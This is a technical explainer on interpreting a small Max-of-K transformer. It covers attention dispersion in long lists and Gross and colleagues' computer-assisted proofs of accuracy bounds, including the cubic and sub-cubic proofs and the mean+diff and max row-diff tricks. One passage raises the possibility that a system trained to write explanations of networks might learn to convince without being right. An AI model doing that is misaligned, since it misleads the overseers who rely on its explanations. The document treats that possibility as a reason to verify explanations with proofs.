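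Models in a small independent project also made errors of this kind. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Transformers*, Thaker started from the same collection of open problems by Nanda and trained models on lists of two and three values. His example configuration matches the model of Gross and colleagues in most respects. The work is a single-author preprint that he describes as practice in interpretability, so it is weaker evidence than a result from 151 models.

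Accuracy on Thaker's validation lists, which he had kept out of training, stopped rising at about 96%. The model answered 53 for [53, 54], 6 for [7, 6], 49 for [49, 53] and 44 for [44, 45, 15], each time returning the second-largest value. Thaker also plotted the attention. The head attended to the larger value in [2, 40] and [50, 42], but split its attention between the two values in a list that the model got wrong.

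Only 126 of the 4,096 possible lists of two (3.1%) have a gap of one, so errors on adjacent values can't account for the whole 4% error rate. If the validation lists are a fair sample, the model must also fail at wider gaps, as it did for [49, 53].

Thaker's main explanation is that the training data left out some combinations. He argues that a model that has never seen 44 and 45 together has no chance to learn which is larger. This argument has some merit for adjacent numbers, because every other number is either smaller than both or larger than both, so comparing them with a third number gives no direct information about their order. The model would have to infer the order from the general trend of the scores.

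The explanation works less well for his other examples. The model could learn the order of 49 and 53 indirectly, from training lists that compare them with 50, 51 or 52. Even for adjacent numbers, [44, 45] and [45, 44] are separate lists, so an ordinary random split would often keep one of them in training. The error on [44, 45, 15] is even harder to explain this way. There are 378 lists of three that contain both 44 and 45, and a random split would almost certainly leave many of them in the training data. If missing pairs were the main problem, accuracy should have been much higher for lists of three than for lists of two, but it was about 96% for both.

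A shallow slope fits the split attention better. With a slope of 1.236, the larger value in [49, 53] would get 99.3% of the attention. A split of, say, 60 to 40 at a gap of four would mean a slope of only

$$\frac{\ln(60/40)}{4} \approx 0.10$$

A shallow slope alone can't make a single runner-up win, because the threshold for one copy is zero. But it lowers the margin, so uneven rows, position or the direct path can decide the answer. The scores might also rise steeply overall but be nearly equal for 49 and 53. Thaker suggests that the model may have had too little training on close values, which would fit either explanation.

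His choice of loss may also have contributed. He trained with mean squared error, and if he applied it to the numerical answers, missing by one would add almost nothing to the loss compared with missing by thirty.

Thaker got much better results with lists of variable length. He drew between one and ten random values for each list and filled the remaining places with zeros. The model reached about 99.92% on lists it had not seen. Thaker attributes the improvement to the pairs now appearing together in longer lists, but the new data differed in other ways. He drew from a far larger set of lists, and close values occur more often in longer ones. About 3% of random lists of two have a gap of one, compared with 15% of random lists of ten. More practice on close values could have produced a steeper slope even if no particular pairs had been missing before.

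Two checks would help decide between the explanations. The first is to test the model on close pairs that were in its training data. If it also fails on those, missing pairs are not the main cause. The second is to read the score slope from the weights, which Thaker leaves to future work.

### Why longer lists spread the attention

The model can fail more easily as the list length K grows, because the runner-up can occur up to K − 1 times. In a list of 20 values, with a slope of 1.236, a single maximum that exceeds nineteen copies of the runner-up by one gets only 15% of the attention. It would have to exceed them by three to get more than half. For a gap of one to be enough, the slope would have to be above ln(19), about 2.94.

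Training on longer lists might produce a steeper slope. The share of random lists with a gap of one rises from 6% at K = 4 to 27% at K = 20, so training penalises mistakes on close values more often. The models that Gross and colleagues trained on lists of up to 20 values still have an average accuracy of at least 99.5%, but this is weak evidence about the slope, since a random list very rarely has nineteen copies of the runner-up.

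No finite slope is enough for every length. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved this for softmax attention in general. Suppose that all attention scores lie between a lowest value and a highest value, and that these differ by δ. In a list of n items, the attention weight α of any one item then satisfies

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le \alpha \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

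The upper limit follows from putting the highest possible score in the numerator of the softmax and the lowest in all n terms of the denominator. Swapping the two scores gives the lower limit. If δ stays fixed while n grows, every weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n, an effect that Veličković and colleagues call dispersion.

Their theorem extends this to whole transformers. With a finite vocabulary, the embeddings are a finite set of vectors, and the MLPs and attention layers keep them within a bounded region, no matter how long the input is. The scores therefore stay within fixed limits in every layer, so attention disperses in every head that attends to the whole input.

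The general bound is very loose for the Max-of-K head. The head's scores span about 63 × 1.236 = 78 points, so the upper limit stays above 1 until the list has more than 10³³ items. But in the worst lists, a single maximum gets less than half the attention once there are four runner-ups one below it, because only the difference between the maximum's score and the runner-ups' score matters.

Random long lists are a milder case. If a list is long enough for every value from 0 to 63 to occur about equally often, each single 63 gets very little attention, but there are many of them. Together they get

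$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s} + e^{-2s} + \dots} = 1 - e^{-s} \approx 0.71$$

for a slope of 1.236, at any length. Since all copies of 63 write the same vector apart from the position terms, the head can still return the right answer. Dispersion is harmful when one maximum stands against a growing number of smaller values.

Veličković and colleagues use this case to show that dispersion leads to errors. Their list contains one value a, and the rest are copies of a smaller value b. Once the weight of a is too small for the computer's number format to represent, the head's output is the same as for a list that contains only b. The two lists have different correct answers, so the model must get at least one wrong. The argument applies to a single head followed by an MLP, without a skip connection. Veličković and colleagues also sketch an extension to deep transformers and note that skip connections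 can preserve information about a for longer. In the Max-of-K model, the direct path can do this only if the maximum is the query token.

### The max-retrieval experiment

Veličković and colleagues trained a one-head model on a related task to see how soon errors appear in practice. Each item has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes. The model has to return the class of the item with the highest priority. Unlike the Max-of-K model, it has an MLP before the attention head and another after it. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items, then tested it on larger sets and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

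| Items in the set | Accuracy | Accuracy with adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

At 16,384 items, the model does little better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. Plots of its attention show a sharp peak on the right item at 16 items, but nearly even weights on very large sets.

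Besides dispersion, another probable cause is that larger sets have closer values at the top, because the priorities are random numbers in a fixed interval. For n items, the average difference between the highest and second-highest priority is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. The head therefore has to distinguish much closer values while dividing its attention among many more items. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that on larger sets the head can give the wrong item the highest score, in which case sharper attention makes the error worse.

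They also measured the score range, δ, in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. δ averaged 5.7 over the model's heads. A head with that range can put at most about 7% of its attention on any one of 4,000 tokens. The widest range was 14.8, which is enough to put more than 99% on one token, so dispersion at this length limits some heads far more than others.

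### Sharpening the softmax

The last column of the table shows the remedy that Veličković and colleagues tested. The softmax can divide all scores by a number called the temperature, and a temperature below 1 sharpens the attention. Their method chooses a lower temperature when the attention weights are more spread out, using a formula that they fitted to examples. It does not change the trained weights. The largest gain in the table is 3.9 percentage points, at 1,024 items. They call the method ad hoc and point out that their theorem still applies to it.

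In the Max-of-K model, halving the temperature would double the slope to about 2.47. One maximum could then win against eleven adjacent runner-ups instead of three, if copying stayed equally strong. At a temperature of zero, the head would put all its attention on the highest score, and the number of runner-ups would no longer matter. This would be safe only if the scores were always in the right order. The max-retrieval model sometimes gets the order wrong, and Veličković and colleagues warn that zero temperature would lower its accuracy. They add that training large transformers with such hard attention tends to work badly.

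*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) uses a related fix in models that predict a number from a set of items. The attention temperature depends on how far the items' vectors lie from their average, so attention becomes sharper when the items are similar. The numbers in a list such as [41, 41, 42, 41] are also similar, but the method was designed for a different task.

Veličković and colleagues see more promise in replacing the softmax, at least in part. Sigmoid attention, for example, gives each item a weight that does not depend on the others, so additional runners-up don't reduce the weight of the maximum. But this independence makes it harder for the head to rank the items, which it must do for Max-of-K.

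## Stating an accuracy bound and proving it by checking every list

Gross and colleagues proved accuracy bounds that limit how many wrong answers a search can have missed. The bounds all have the same form.

### The form of the theorem

Let M be a trained model, D a probability distribution over lists, and f a function that scores the model's answer to a list **t**. Each theorem then reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}\sim D}\big[f(\mathbf{t}, M(\mathbf{t}))\big] \ge b$$

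The left side is the model's average score on lists drawn from D. For Max-of-K, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D gives every list the same probability, so the average score is the accuracy and b is the accuracy bound. At K = 4, a theorem with b = 0.98 would mean that the model gets at most 335,544 of the 16,777,216 lists wrong.

The theorem above is about how one particular set of weights behaves over all inputs, which sets it apart from two more common kinds of guarantee. Much of the earlier work on verifying neural networks proves local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input don't change the output. Generalisation bounds, from learning theory, are about a training procedure and the models it tends to produce.

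### The two parts of a proof

The first part is a computation C, a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The second part, Q, is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy:

$$C(M') \le \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}\sim D}\big[f(\mathbf{t}, M'(\mathbf{t}))\big] \quad \text{for every model } M' \text{ of this architecture}$$

Running C on the trained model M gives b. The complete proof is Q together with a record of that run.

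Q has to hold for any weights, including those of an untrained model. C can be designed to use a pattern, such as attention scores that rise with the attended token, but Q can't depend on that pattern being present. If a model lacks it, C has to return a lower number, so a wrong interpretation makes the bound weaker but never false. Because Q holds for any weights, the same argument covers all 151 models, and only C has to be rerun for each one.

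The simplest valid program returns 0 whatever the weights are, which gives a vacuous bound. Q is then trivial, because accuracy can't be negative, and the record is practically empty. Gross and colleagues call this the null proof.

### Why the record stands for proof length

Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the record of running C. They ignore Q because, they argue, any reasonable Q is much shorter than even the list of the model's weights. This is debatable for a model with only 8,320 weights, since the argument behind some of their proofs fills several pages. But leaving out Q makes little difference, because even their shortest records contain about two million arithmetic operations.

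They report the length in two ways: as a formula for how the cost grows with the size of the model and the list, and as an average number of FLOPs. In slides for their NeurIPS presentation, Gross and colleagues define length simply as the cost of running the computation. A reader who wants to check the proof has to follow every step of the record, so this is also the cost of checking it. (In some formal systems, checking a proof can take far longer than reading it. For those, they would count the steps of the checker instead.)

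The computation counted for a proof doesn't include the work of finding it. Gross told Filan that the time researchers spend studying a network is normally left out. When C uses a singular value decomposition, Gross and colleagues also count only the computation needed to verify it, which means checking that the vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and that the factors multiply back to the original matrix.

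A short proof is of little use if its bound b is far below the true accuracy, so they also report b divided by the true accuracy. This ratio is 0 for the null proof and 1 for a perfect bound.

### Running all the lists

The brute-force proof scores 1 because its bound is the accuracy itself. Its C runs the model on each of the 64⁴ lists, counts the right answers, and divides by 64⁴. Q takes one line, because the two sides of the inequality are equal by definition. The proof uses no knowledge of how the model works, and almost all its length is in the record of running C.

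C can also check only some of the lists and count the rest as wrong, in which case r right answers prove an accuracy of at least r/64⁴. Checking half the lists gives a bound of about 50%, and the bound rises in proportion to the computation until it reaches the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues use this linear relationship as their baseline. A proof that benefits from understanding the model should give a better bound for the same amount of computation.

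Gross and colleagues estimate that the full run at K = 4 takes about 2⁴⁰ FLOPs, and a direct count gives about the same figure. If the network carries out every matrix multiplication at all four positions, with one multiplication and one addition per term, the embedding and unembedding take 16,384 operations each, the head's four matrices take 8,192 each, and the attention scores and averages take about 2,000 together. The total is about 67,600 operations per list, or roughly 2¹⁶, and there are 2²⁴ lists, which gives about 2⁴⁰ operations.

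The table extends the direct count to longer lists and compares it with the published estimates.

| K | Number of lists | FLOPs, direct count | FLOPs, published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2²⁴ | 2⁴⁰ | 2⁴⁰ |
| 5 | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁶ | 2⁵⁴ |
| 10 | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁷⁷ | 2⁸⁶ |
| 20 | 2¹²⁰ | 2¹³⁹ | 2¹⁴⁸ |

The published figure for K = 4 doesn't fit with the other three. Going from four tokens to five multiplies the number of lists by 2⁶, but the estimate rises by a factor of 2¹⁴. Extending the pattern of the longer lists back to K = 4 gives about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs, or 2²³ per list, more than a hundred times the direct count. Gross and colleagues obtained their figures by running their code on placeholder arrays, which have a shape but no contents, and adding up the operations, but this method doesn't explain the jump.

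The running time suggests that the lower figure, 2⁴⁰, is right for K = 4. Gross reported a time of about a minute, so 2⁴⁰ operations would mean about 15 billion per second, which is plausible for an ordinary processor, while 2⁴⁷ would require nearly two trillion per second. Comparisons with shorter proofs at K = 4 should therefore use 2⁴⁰, and the estimates for longer lists may be hundreds of times too high.

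At K = 20 the discrepancy doesn't matter in practice, since even the direct count is around 2⁶⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. Reducing the work per list doesn't help much either. The five lookup tables cut it from 67,600 operations to fewer than a thousand, but one extra token multiplies the number of lists by 64, which cancels nearly all of that saving. A proof for long lists therefore has to deal with many lists at once.

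### Why not just take a random sample?

Random sampling gives a good estimate of accuracy for much less work. If we run the model on n random lists, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin of error at 95% confidence of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For n = 10,000 this is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, whatever the true accuracy is. An exact binomial calculation gives a narrower range for a model that is nearly always right. An average model would get about eight of the 10,000 lists wrong, which puts its accuracy between 99.84% and 99.97%. As a partial brute-force proof, the same 10,000 runs would only establish an accuracy of at least about 0.06%.

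The margin of error also doesn't depend on K, so a sample of 10,000 lists is as informative at K = 20 as at K = 4. Gross and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the models for longer lists by importance sampling, which draws some lists more often than others and corrects for this with weights.

So a proof is unnecessary for anyone who only wants to know the average accuracy on a known distribution and can accept a small chance of error.

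In his conversation with Filan, Gross first replied that a proof covers all the edge cases, including ones a random sample usually misses, such as the 252 lists where three numbers are each one below the maximum. Filan countered that overall accuracy is the wrong measure if the concern is rare but very bad failures. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as stated, because a 98% bound would still hold if the model failed on all 252 of those lists.

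Gross answered that the proofs contain more information than the final number. Each proof divides the lists into groups, bounds the worst case within each group, and combines the results. If a proof certifies a whole group, that group contains no failures, however small it is. Errors could remain only in the groups it fails to certify.

His other reply is that proofs can test explanations. Suppose an automated system writes explanations of what the parts of a network do, as OpenAI had a language model do for individual neurons. It's hard to tell how far to trust such explanations, and a system trained to produce convincing ones might learn to convince without being right. Testing the network on a random sample of inputs doesn't help, because that measures the network's accuracy without testing any explanation of it. If the system has to turn its explanation into a proof, we can grade the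 proof by its length and its bound. According to Gross, the project began as an attempt to get proofs about networks and only later became a way to measure explanations.

Such an argument could also use sampling. Filan suggested checking randomly chosen entries of a large matrix product instead of computing all of them, which would give a bound that holds with high probability. Gross thought this was promising and said he was looking for someone to work on it. He had started with proofs because their theory is more settled and combining them doesn't require assumptions about whether different random checks are independent.

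### Changing the distribution of lists

Dividing the lists into groups also makes it easy to change D. Suppose group i has probability pᵢ under some distribution, and the proof shows that the model answers at least a share bᵢ of that group correctly. If the lists within each group keep their relative probabilities, then

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \sum_i p_i\, b_i$$

For a different distribution of this kind, only the weights pᵢ change.

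For example, suppose a proof certifies exactly the lists whose maximum is 7 or more. If all 64⁴ lists are equally likely, the bound is 99.986%. For someone who uses the model only on values from 0 to 9, the bound falls to 76%, because 2,401 of those 10,000 lists have a maximum of 6 or less. For values from 0 to 6, it is zero. Recalculating the bound for each range doesn't require running the model again.

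If the new distribution also changes the probabilities within a group, a share such as 90% no longer carries over, because the other 10% might have become more likely. A group that the proof certifies completely stays certified however its lists are weighted. This is useful when future inputs are unknown or an adversary chooses them, because there is then no known distribution to sample from. Gross and colleagues warn that the bound may be poor if the new distribution is far from uniform, because their proofs may not use enough computation on the lists that have become common.

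The score f can also be changed, for example to log-loss, which takes into account how confident the model is as well as whether it is right. Log-loss depends on logit differences, which the proofs already bound. Extending the brute-force proof to log-loss is straightforward, but some of the shorter proofs would need an additional bound for lists that they currently count as wrong.

### Replacing the unexplained parts with their worst values

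Gross and colleagues tested EQKP with zero ablation. Two common variants are mean ablation, which replaces the parts that an interpretation treats as unimportant with their average value, and resample ablation, which replaces them with values from other, randomly chosen inputs. If accuracy stays high, the parts probably don't matter much on typical inputs, but the model might still fail on particular lists with the real values restored.

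Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts of the model with whichever of their possible values make it perform worst. If the model still gives the right answer, it also does so with the real values, since those can't be worse.

Suppose that in the earlier example, [17, 41, 42, 5], the position corrections for query token 5 range from −0.31 to +0.31. Pessimal ablation gives 42 the lowest correction and 41 the highest, so 42 gets 65% of the attention instead of 77%. If the head copies both values equally well, the logit margin falls from 11.9 to about 6.5. The margin is still positive, so under these assumptions one check shows that the model is right for all six orders of the first three tokens, which would otherwise take six runs.

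The worst values can be too pessimistic to be useful. If we allowed every possible set of attention weights, the worst choice would put no attention on the maximum, and the bound would be 0%. A useful proof has to limit the weights using facts about the trained scores. It can still include combinations that no real list produces, which Gross and colleagues call relaxations. These keep the proof valid, because considering extra bad cases can only lower the bound, and they often take less computation to check than the real lists.

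### Rounding and hand-written arguments

Q is an argument about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. The model that people run therefore differs slightly from the one in the theorem, and the computed value of C differs slightly from its exact value. Let ε be a limit on the error in C and ε′ a limit on the difference in accuracy between the two versions of the model. The guarantee for the model as it runs is then

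$$\text{accuracy} \ge b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'$$

Gross and colleagues left computing both limits to future work, and expect that existing methods for verifying numerical software can supply them. Rounding probably has a tiny effect, since it can change an answer only if the logit margin is extremely close to zero, but a proof should provide more certainty than that. Brute force largely avoids the problem because it can count the floating-point model's answers directly, whereas the shorter proofs rely on algebra that holds exactly only for real numbers.

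No computer checked the reasoning. In the paper, "computer-assisted proof" refers to running C, a program written in PyTorch, an ordinary machine-learning library. In March 2025 Gross, one of the developers of the proof assistant Coq, told Filan that Q was still on pen and paper but could be done in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Until someone does this, trusting a bound means trusting both the written argument and the code that implements C. At K = 4 the exact accuracy is a partial safeguard, because a bound above it would reveal a mistake. It would not reveal a faulty argument that gives a bound below the true accuracy.

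## Shortening the proof with the learned score pattern

Gross and colleagues found proofs that take far less computation than brute force. The longest of these, the cubic proof, checks only pure sequences, which are lists containing no values other than the maximum, the query token and at most one third value. This is enough because, position aside, whether the maximum beats a wrong answer depends on the sign of a sum with one term per token. If the maximum still wins when copies of the most harmful third value fill all the remaining places, it also wins when some of those places hold less harmful values. For position, the proof assumes the least favourable order.

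The resulting 178,816 cases cover all 16.8 million lists. The average accuracy bound is 0.953, and the proof takes about 2²⁵ FLOPs to check, compared with 2⁴⁰ for brute force. But the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, because the proof checks combinations of three tokens. This growth gives the cubic proof its name, and the shorter proofs that avoid it are sub-cubic.

In his conversation with Filan, Gross said he looked for shorter proofs by first deciding how the length should grow with the vocabulary size, which limited how many groups of lists he could check separately. If the length grows with the square of the vocabulary size, for example, the computation can go through all pairs of tokens but not all triples. He then looked for the grouping that captured as much of the model's variation as the limit allowed.

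The cubic proof loops over triples in three places. Gross and colleagues replaced each loop with a worst-case calculation that takes less compute, chosen to fit what they had learned from the weights. In the table, the spread of a row is its largest entry minus its smallest.

| Triple in the cubic proof | What the weights show | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, query token, third token | The attention score rises with the attended token, almost regardless of the query token | One check for all tokens far enough below the maximum |
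| Maximum, third token, wrong answer | Tokens far below the maximum get little attention | The spread of the third token's EVOU row |
| Maximum, query token, wrong answer | The direct path is weak and changes little with the query token | The spread of the query token's EU row |

The maximum remains a separate case throughout, since a proof can't take for granted that what holds for 42 also holds for 43.

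### Checking all smaller tokens at once

Suppose the maximum is 42 and the query token is fixed. The cubic proof checks every possible third token from 0 to 41 separately. The sub-cubic proof sets a smallest gap g, say 3, and treats all tokens from 0 to 39 as one group. It assigns the group the highest attention score of any member and the widest spread of any member's EVOU row. Token 39 will usually have the highest score, while token 12, for example, may have the widest spread. The proof therefore checks a hypothetical token that draws as much attention as 39 and distorts the logits as much as 12. If 42 still has the highest logit, the model is right on every list with this maximum and query token in which all tokens other than 42 are at most 39.

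A case now consists of a maximum, a query token and the number of tokens below the maximum. This gives 6,301 cases at K = 4, about 28 times fewer than before. A case passes if

$$A\,L > (1-A)\,R + D + W$$

Here A is the smallest share of attention that the maximum can get when the tokens are in the least favourable positions. L is the diagonal entry in the maximum's EVOU row minus the next-largest entry in that row. R is the largest spread of any EVOU row in the group, and D is the spread of the query token's EU row. W is the most that the position corrections in PVOU can add to a wrong answer's logit relative to the maximum's.

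The next table shows the advantages and disadvantages of a larger gap. The last two columns are for one maximum and three smaller tokens, with the average score slope of 1.236 and no position corrections. They use L = 7 and R = 72, which are rough figures for the seed 123 model. In that model, the spread of an EVOU row averages 43 and reaches about 72.

| Smallest gap g | Lists with a single maximum that leads by at least g | All lists with a gap of at least g | Attention on the maximum (A) | AL − (1 − A)R |
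|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 100% | 53% | −29.8 |
| 2 | 90.9% | 93.9% | 80% | −9.0 |
| 3 | 85.3% | 88.1% | 93% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 79.8% | 82.5% | 98% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 74.7% | 77.2% | 99.4% | 6.5 |

The proof counts a list as an error if its runner-up is closer than g to the maximum, even if the model answers correctly. Each extra step in g therefore lowers the proved accuracy by five or six percentage points. With a larger g, the smaller tokens also get less attention and the value in the last column rises. The case passes once that value exceeds D + W.

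The percentages in the second column follow from a short count. If the maximum m occurs once and the other three values are at most m − g, the list can take 4(m − g + 1)³ forms. Adding these up over all maxima and dividing by 64⁴ gives

$$\left(\frac{(64-g)(65-g)}{64^2}\right)^2$$

The third column also includes lists in which the maximum repeats, which the proof can certify as well.

### How the proof gets its gaps

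Gross and colleagues use a separate gap for each combination of maximum, query token and number of smaller tokens, and look for the smallest one at which the model gets all the remaining lists right. A single gap for all lists would exclude many of them unnecessarily. For example, with three copies of the maximum and only one smaller token, a gap of 2 leaves 4.8 in the last column, nearly as much as a gap of 4 leaves in the table.

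In its simplest form, this search takes longer than running the model on every list, although Gross and colleagues expect it would be easy to speed up. The proof length includes only the table of gaps and the check of each entry, not the search. Their theorem holds for any table of gaps, so a bad choice can't produce a false bound. If a gap is too small, the case fails and the proof loses all of that case's lists, and if it is too large, the proof leaves out lists that it could have certified.

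In the seed 123 model, most gaps are between 1 and 5. The lists with closer runner-ups make up about 6.9% of the total.

The counting step printed in the paper undercounts slightly. For each free position it counts m − g possible values, but there are m − g + 1 values from 0 to m − g. The bound is still valid, but with a gap of 3 everywhere the undercount would lower it by about four percentage points. If the code behind the published results counts the same way, all the sub-cubic bounds are a little lower than they need to be.

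Gross and colleagues also sketch, but have not implemented, a way to recover some of the close lists. The method would store separate worst cases for tokens inside and outside the gap, along with the score difference between each token and the next. It would also sort the query tokens by how strongly they focus the head on large values, so that the proof could certify lists with closer runner-ups for the strongest of these tokens. These tables have at most two token indices, so the amount of computation would stay quadratic.

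### Worst cases that can't happen together

Bounding each part separately takes little compute, but it can combine worst cases that cannot occur together. The direct path shows how much this can weaken the bound. The left side of the check, AL, can never exceed L, so in the example above the case fails at any gap if D alone is larger than 7. The entries of EU have an average size of about 2.5, and a row of 64 such entries could well have a spread of more than 7.

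Much of this loss comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. L measures the maximum's lead over the closest wrong answer in its EVOU row, while D depends on the answers the direct path helps and hurts most. The direct path tends to favour large answers, so if the closest competitor in the row for 42 is a small number, the two worst cases involve different answers. An exact check would add the two contributions for each wrong answer before picking the worst, but doing this for every maximum and query token again requires a loop over triples.

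### The mean+diff trick

The trick that Gross and colleagues call "mean+diff" removes most of this loss without going through triples. Let f(q, v) be what the direct path adds to the maximum's lead over a wrong answer v when the query token is q. Let h(v, m) be what the head adds when the maximum is m. (This leaves aside the direct path's effect on the maximum's own logit.) The simplest bound takes the two minima separately:

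$$\min_{q,v,m}\big[f(q,v)+h(v,m)\big] \ge \min_{q,v} f(q,v) + \min_{v,m} h(v,m)$$

Now let f̄(v) be the average of f(q, v) over all query tokens. Adding it to h and subtracting it from f leaves the sum unchanged, but gives a different bound:

$$\min_{q,v,m}\big[f(q,v)+h(v,m)\big] \ge \min_{v,m}\big[\bar f(v)+h(v,m)\big] + \min_{q,v}\big[f(q,v)-\bar f(v)\big]$$

The inequality always holds, because the minimum of a sum is never below the sum of the minima. It gives a good bound if f hardly depends on q, because the average then contains most of f, and the trick combines this average with h for the same wrong answer v. Only the small deviations from the average still need a separate worst-case bound.

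Here is an example with invented numbers, for one maximum, two query tokens and two wrong answers:

| Contribution to the maximum's lead | Over wrong answer 60 | Over wrong answer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 5 |
| Direct path, query token 5 | −6 | 0 |
| Direct path, query token 17 | −4 | −1 |
| Direct path, average | −5 | −0.5 |

The true leads are 4 and 5 for query token 5, and 6 and 4 for query token 17, so the smallest is 4. The separate minima, −6 and 5, add up to −1, so the simple bound fails to certify a case that the model gets right. With mean+diff, the head plus the average gives 5 and 4.5. The most negative deviation from the average is −1, so the bound is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, which certifies the case.

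With 64 query tokens, 64 wrong answers and 64 maxima, computing the exact minimum takes 262,144 sums. Mean+diff takes about 12,000 steps, with 4,096 each for computing the averages, adding them to h, and computing the deviations. Its result is below the exact minimum by at most twice the largest deviation. If f varied strongly with the query token, the bound would still be valid but could be worse than the simple one.

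Gross and colleagues apply the trick to the direct path and to the share of attention on the maximum, and average both over the query tokens. This raises the sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702. Another summary, such as the first component of a singular value decomposition, can replace the average. Splitting off the average position embedding to form EQKE and EQKP uses the same idea.

### Low-rank versions of the QK table and the direct path

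The proof so far multiplies out EQKE, EVOU and EU. For vocabulary size v and width d, each table takes about v²d multiplications, or 131,072 for the Max-of-K model. EQKE is very close to a rank-one matrix, so two vectors and a singular value describe most of it. To save computation, the proof also has to bound the remainder without multiplying it out.

Attention depends only on the differences within a row of EQKE, so the proof needs an upper bound on the difference between any two entries in the same row of the remainder.

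One such limit comes from the largest singular value, σ₁, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. To subtract entry j from entry i in every row of a matrix M, we can multiply M by a vector with 1 in place i, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the result has length at most √2·σ₁, and no single difference can be larger than that:

$$|M_{r,i}-M_{r,j}| \le \sqrt2\,\sigma_1(M)$$

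This plain bound must hold even for a matrix whose whole effect falls on one pair of entries in one row. A remainder that looks like noise spreads its effect over thousands of entries, so the true differences between entries in a row are much smaller than the bound.

The "max row-diff trick" uses the individual entries instead. Suppose M is a product AB. The difference between two entries in row r is then

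$$(AB)_{r,i}-(AB)_{r,j} = \sum_k A_{r,k}\,(B_{k,i}-B_{k,j}) \le \sum_k |A_{r,k}|\;\max_{i',j'}\,(B_{k,i'}-B_{k,j'})$$

The maximum on the right is the spread of row k of B. It doesn't depend on r, so we compute it only once for each k. If A is 64 × 32 and B is 32 × 64, computing the right side means going through 4,096 entries, while the full product takes 131,072 multiplications.

This saving makes the bound looser, because the worst pair of columns is chosen separately for each row of B. For example, if a row of A is (2, −1) and the rows of B are (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), the product is (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), and its largest difference is 0.1. The bound is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, because it ignores that the two contributions nearly cancel.

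For EU, the two factors are the query embeddings and the unembedding, so the trick applies directly. EQKE is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues take the two largest components out of each embedding matrix and the largest component out of each of Q and K. Multiplying out the sums gives 36 products. Of these, 35 contain at least one rank-one factor and take little computation to evaluate exactly. The other is the product of what is left of the four matrices.

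They compared several bounds on this remainder in the seed 123 model. The last column of the table divides each bound by 7, roughly the rise in score per unit of token value before the division by √32. The result is how many units of token value the error could offset.

| Method | Bound on the row difference | In units of token value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying everything out (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
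| Max row-diff, after taking two components out of all four matrices | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Max row-diff | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the remainder | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four factors, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

The two single max row-diff entries come from multiplying the four factors together until two matrices are left, then applying the trick once. The resulting bounds are three to four times the true value, which is good enough because an error worth about one unit of token value raises the required gap by only about one. The Frobenius norm in the last row is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is easier to compute than σ₁ and never smaller.

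### The bounds at K = 4

Gross and colleagues combined ten ways of bounding the QK remainder with five ways of handling the direct path, and tried each combination with and without mean+diff. This gives 100 sub-cubic proofs. The table shows results for the main types, averaged over the 151 models.

| Part that the proof doesn't multiply out | Bound | Weaker version | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.702 ± 0.033 | 0.349 (without mean+diff) | 2²¹ |
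| QK table | 0.675 ± 0.035 | 0.284 (plain singular-value bound) | 2²² |
| Direct path | 0.633 ± 0.062 | 0.0000034 (plain singular-value bound) | 2²¹ |
| QK table and direct path | 0.610 ± 0.060 | 0.0000034 (plain singular-value bound) | 2²¹ |
| QK table, with no products of its factors | 0.316 ± 0.037 | | 2²¹ |
| QK table, with no products of its factors, and direct path | 0.283 ± 0.036 | | 2²¹ |

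The best sub-cubic proof takes about a sixteenth of the computation of the cubic proof, but its accuracy bound is 25 percentage points lower. Lists with close runner-ups explain only part of this loss. For the seed 123 model, the version with a low-rank QK table gives a bound of 0.784, so it fails to certify 21.6% of lists. Close runner-ups account for 6.9%, and most of the rest must come from assuming worst cases that are too pessimistic.

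The plain singular-value bound alone probably doesn't explain the 0.284 in the second row. Gross and colleagues also plotted proofs that use this bound for the QK remainder, and their fitted line gives about 0.56 for an average model. The proof in that row most likely leaves out mean+diff as well.

With the plain bound on the direct path, the result is vacuous, since a share of 0.0000034 is only about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. These are almost certainly lists of one repeated value, such as [42, 42, 42, 42], for which the proof compares the logits directly and doesn't need the general bound. There are 64 such lists, and the head typically fails to copy about the seven lowest values, which leaves about 57. For all other lists, the plain bound on the direct path's effect is so large that the proof can't guarantee the head outweighs it.

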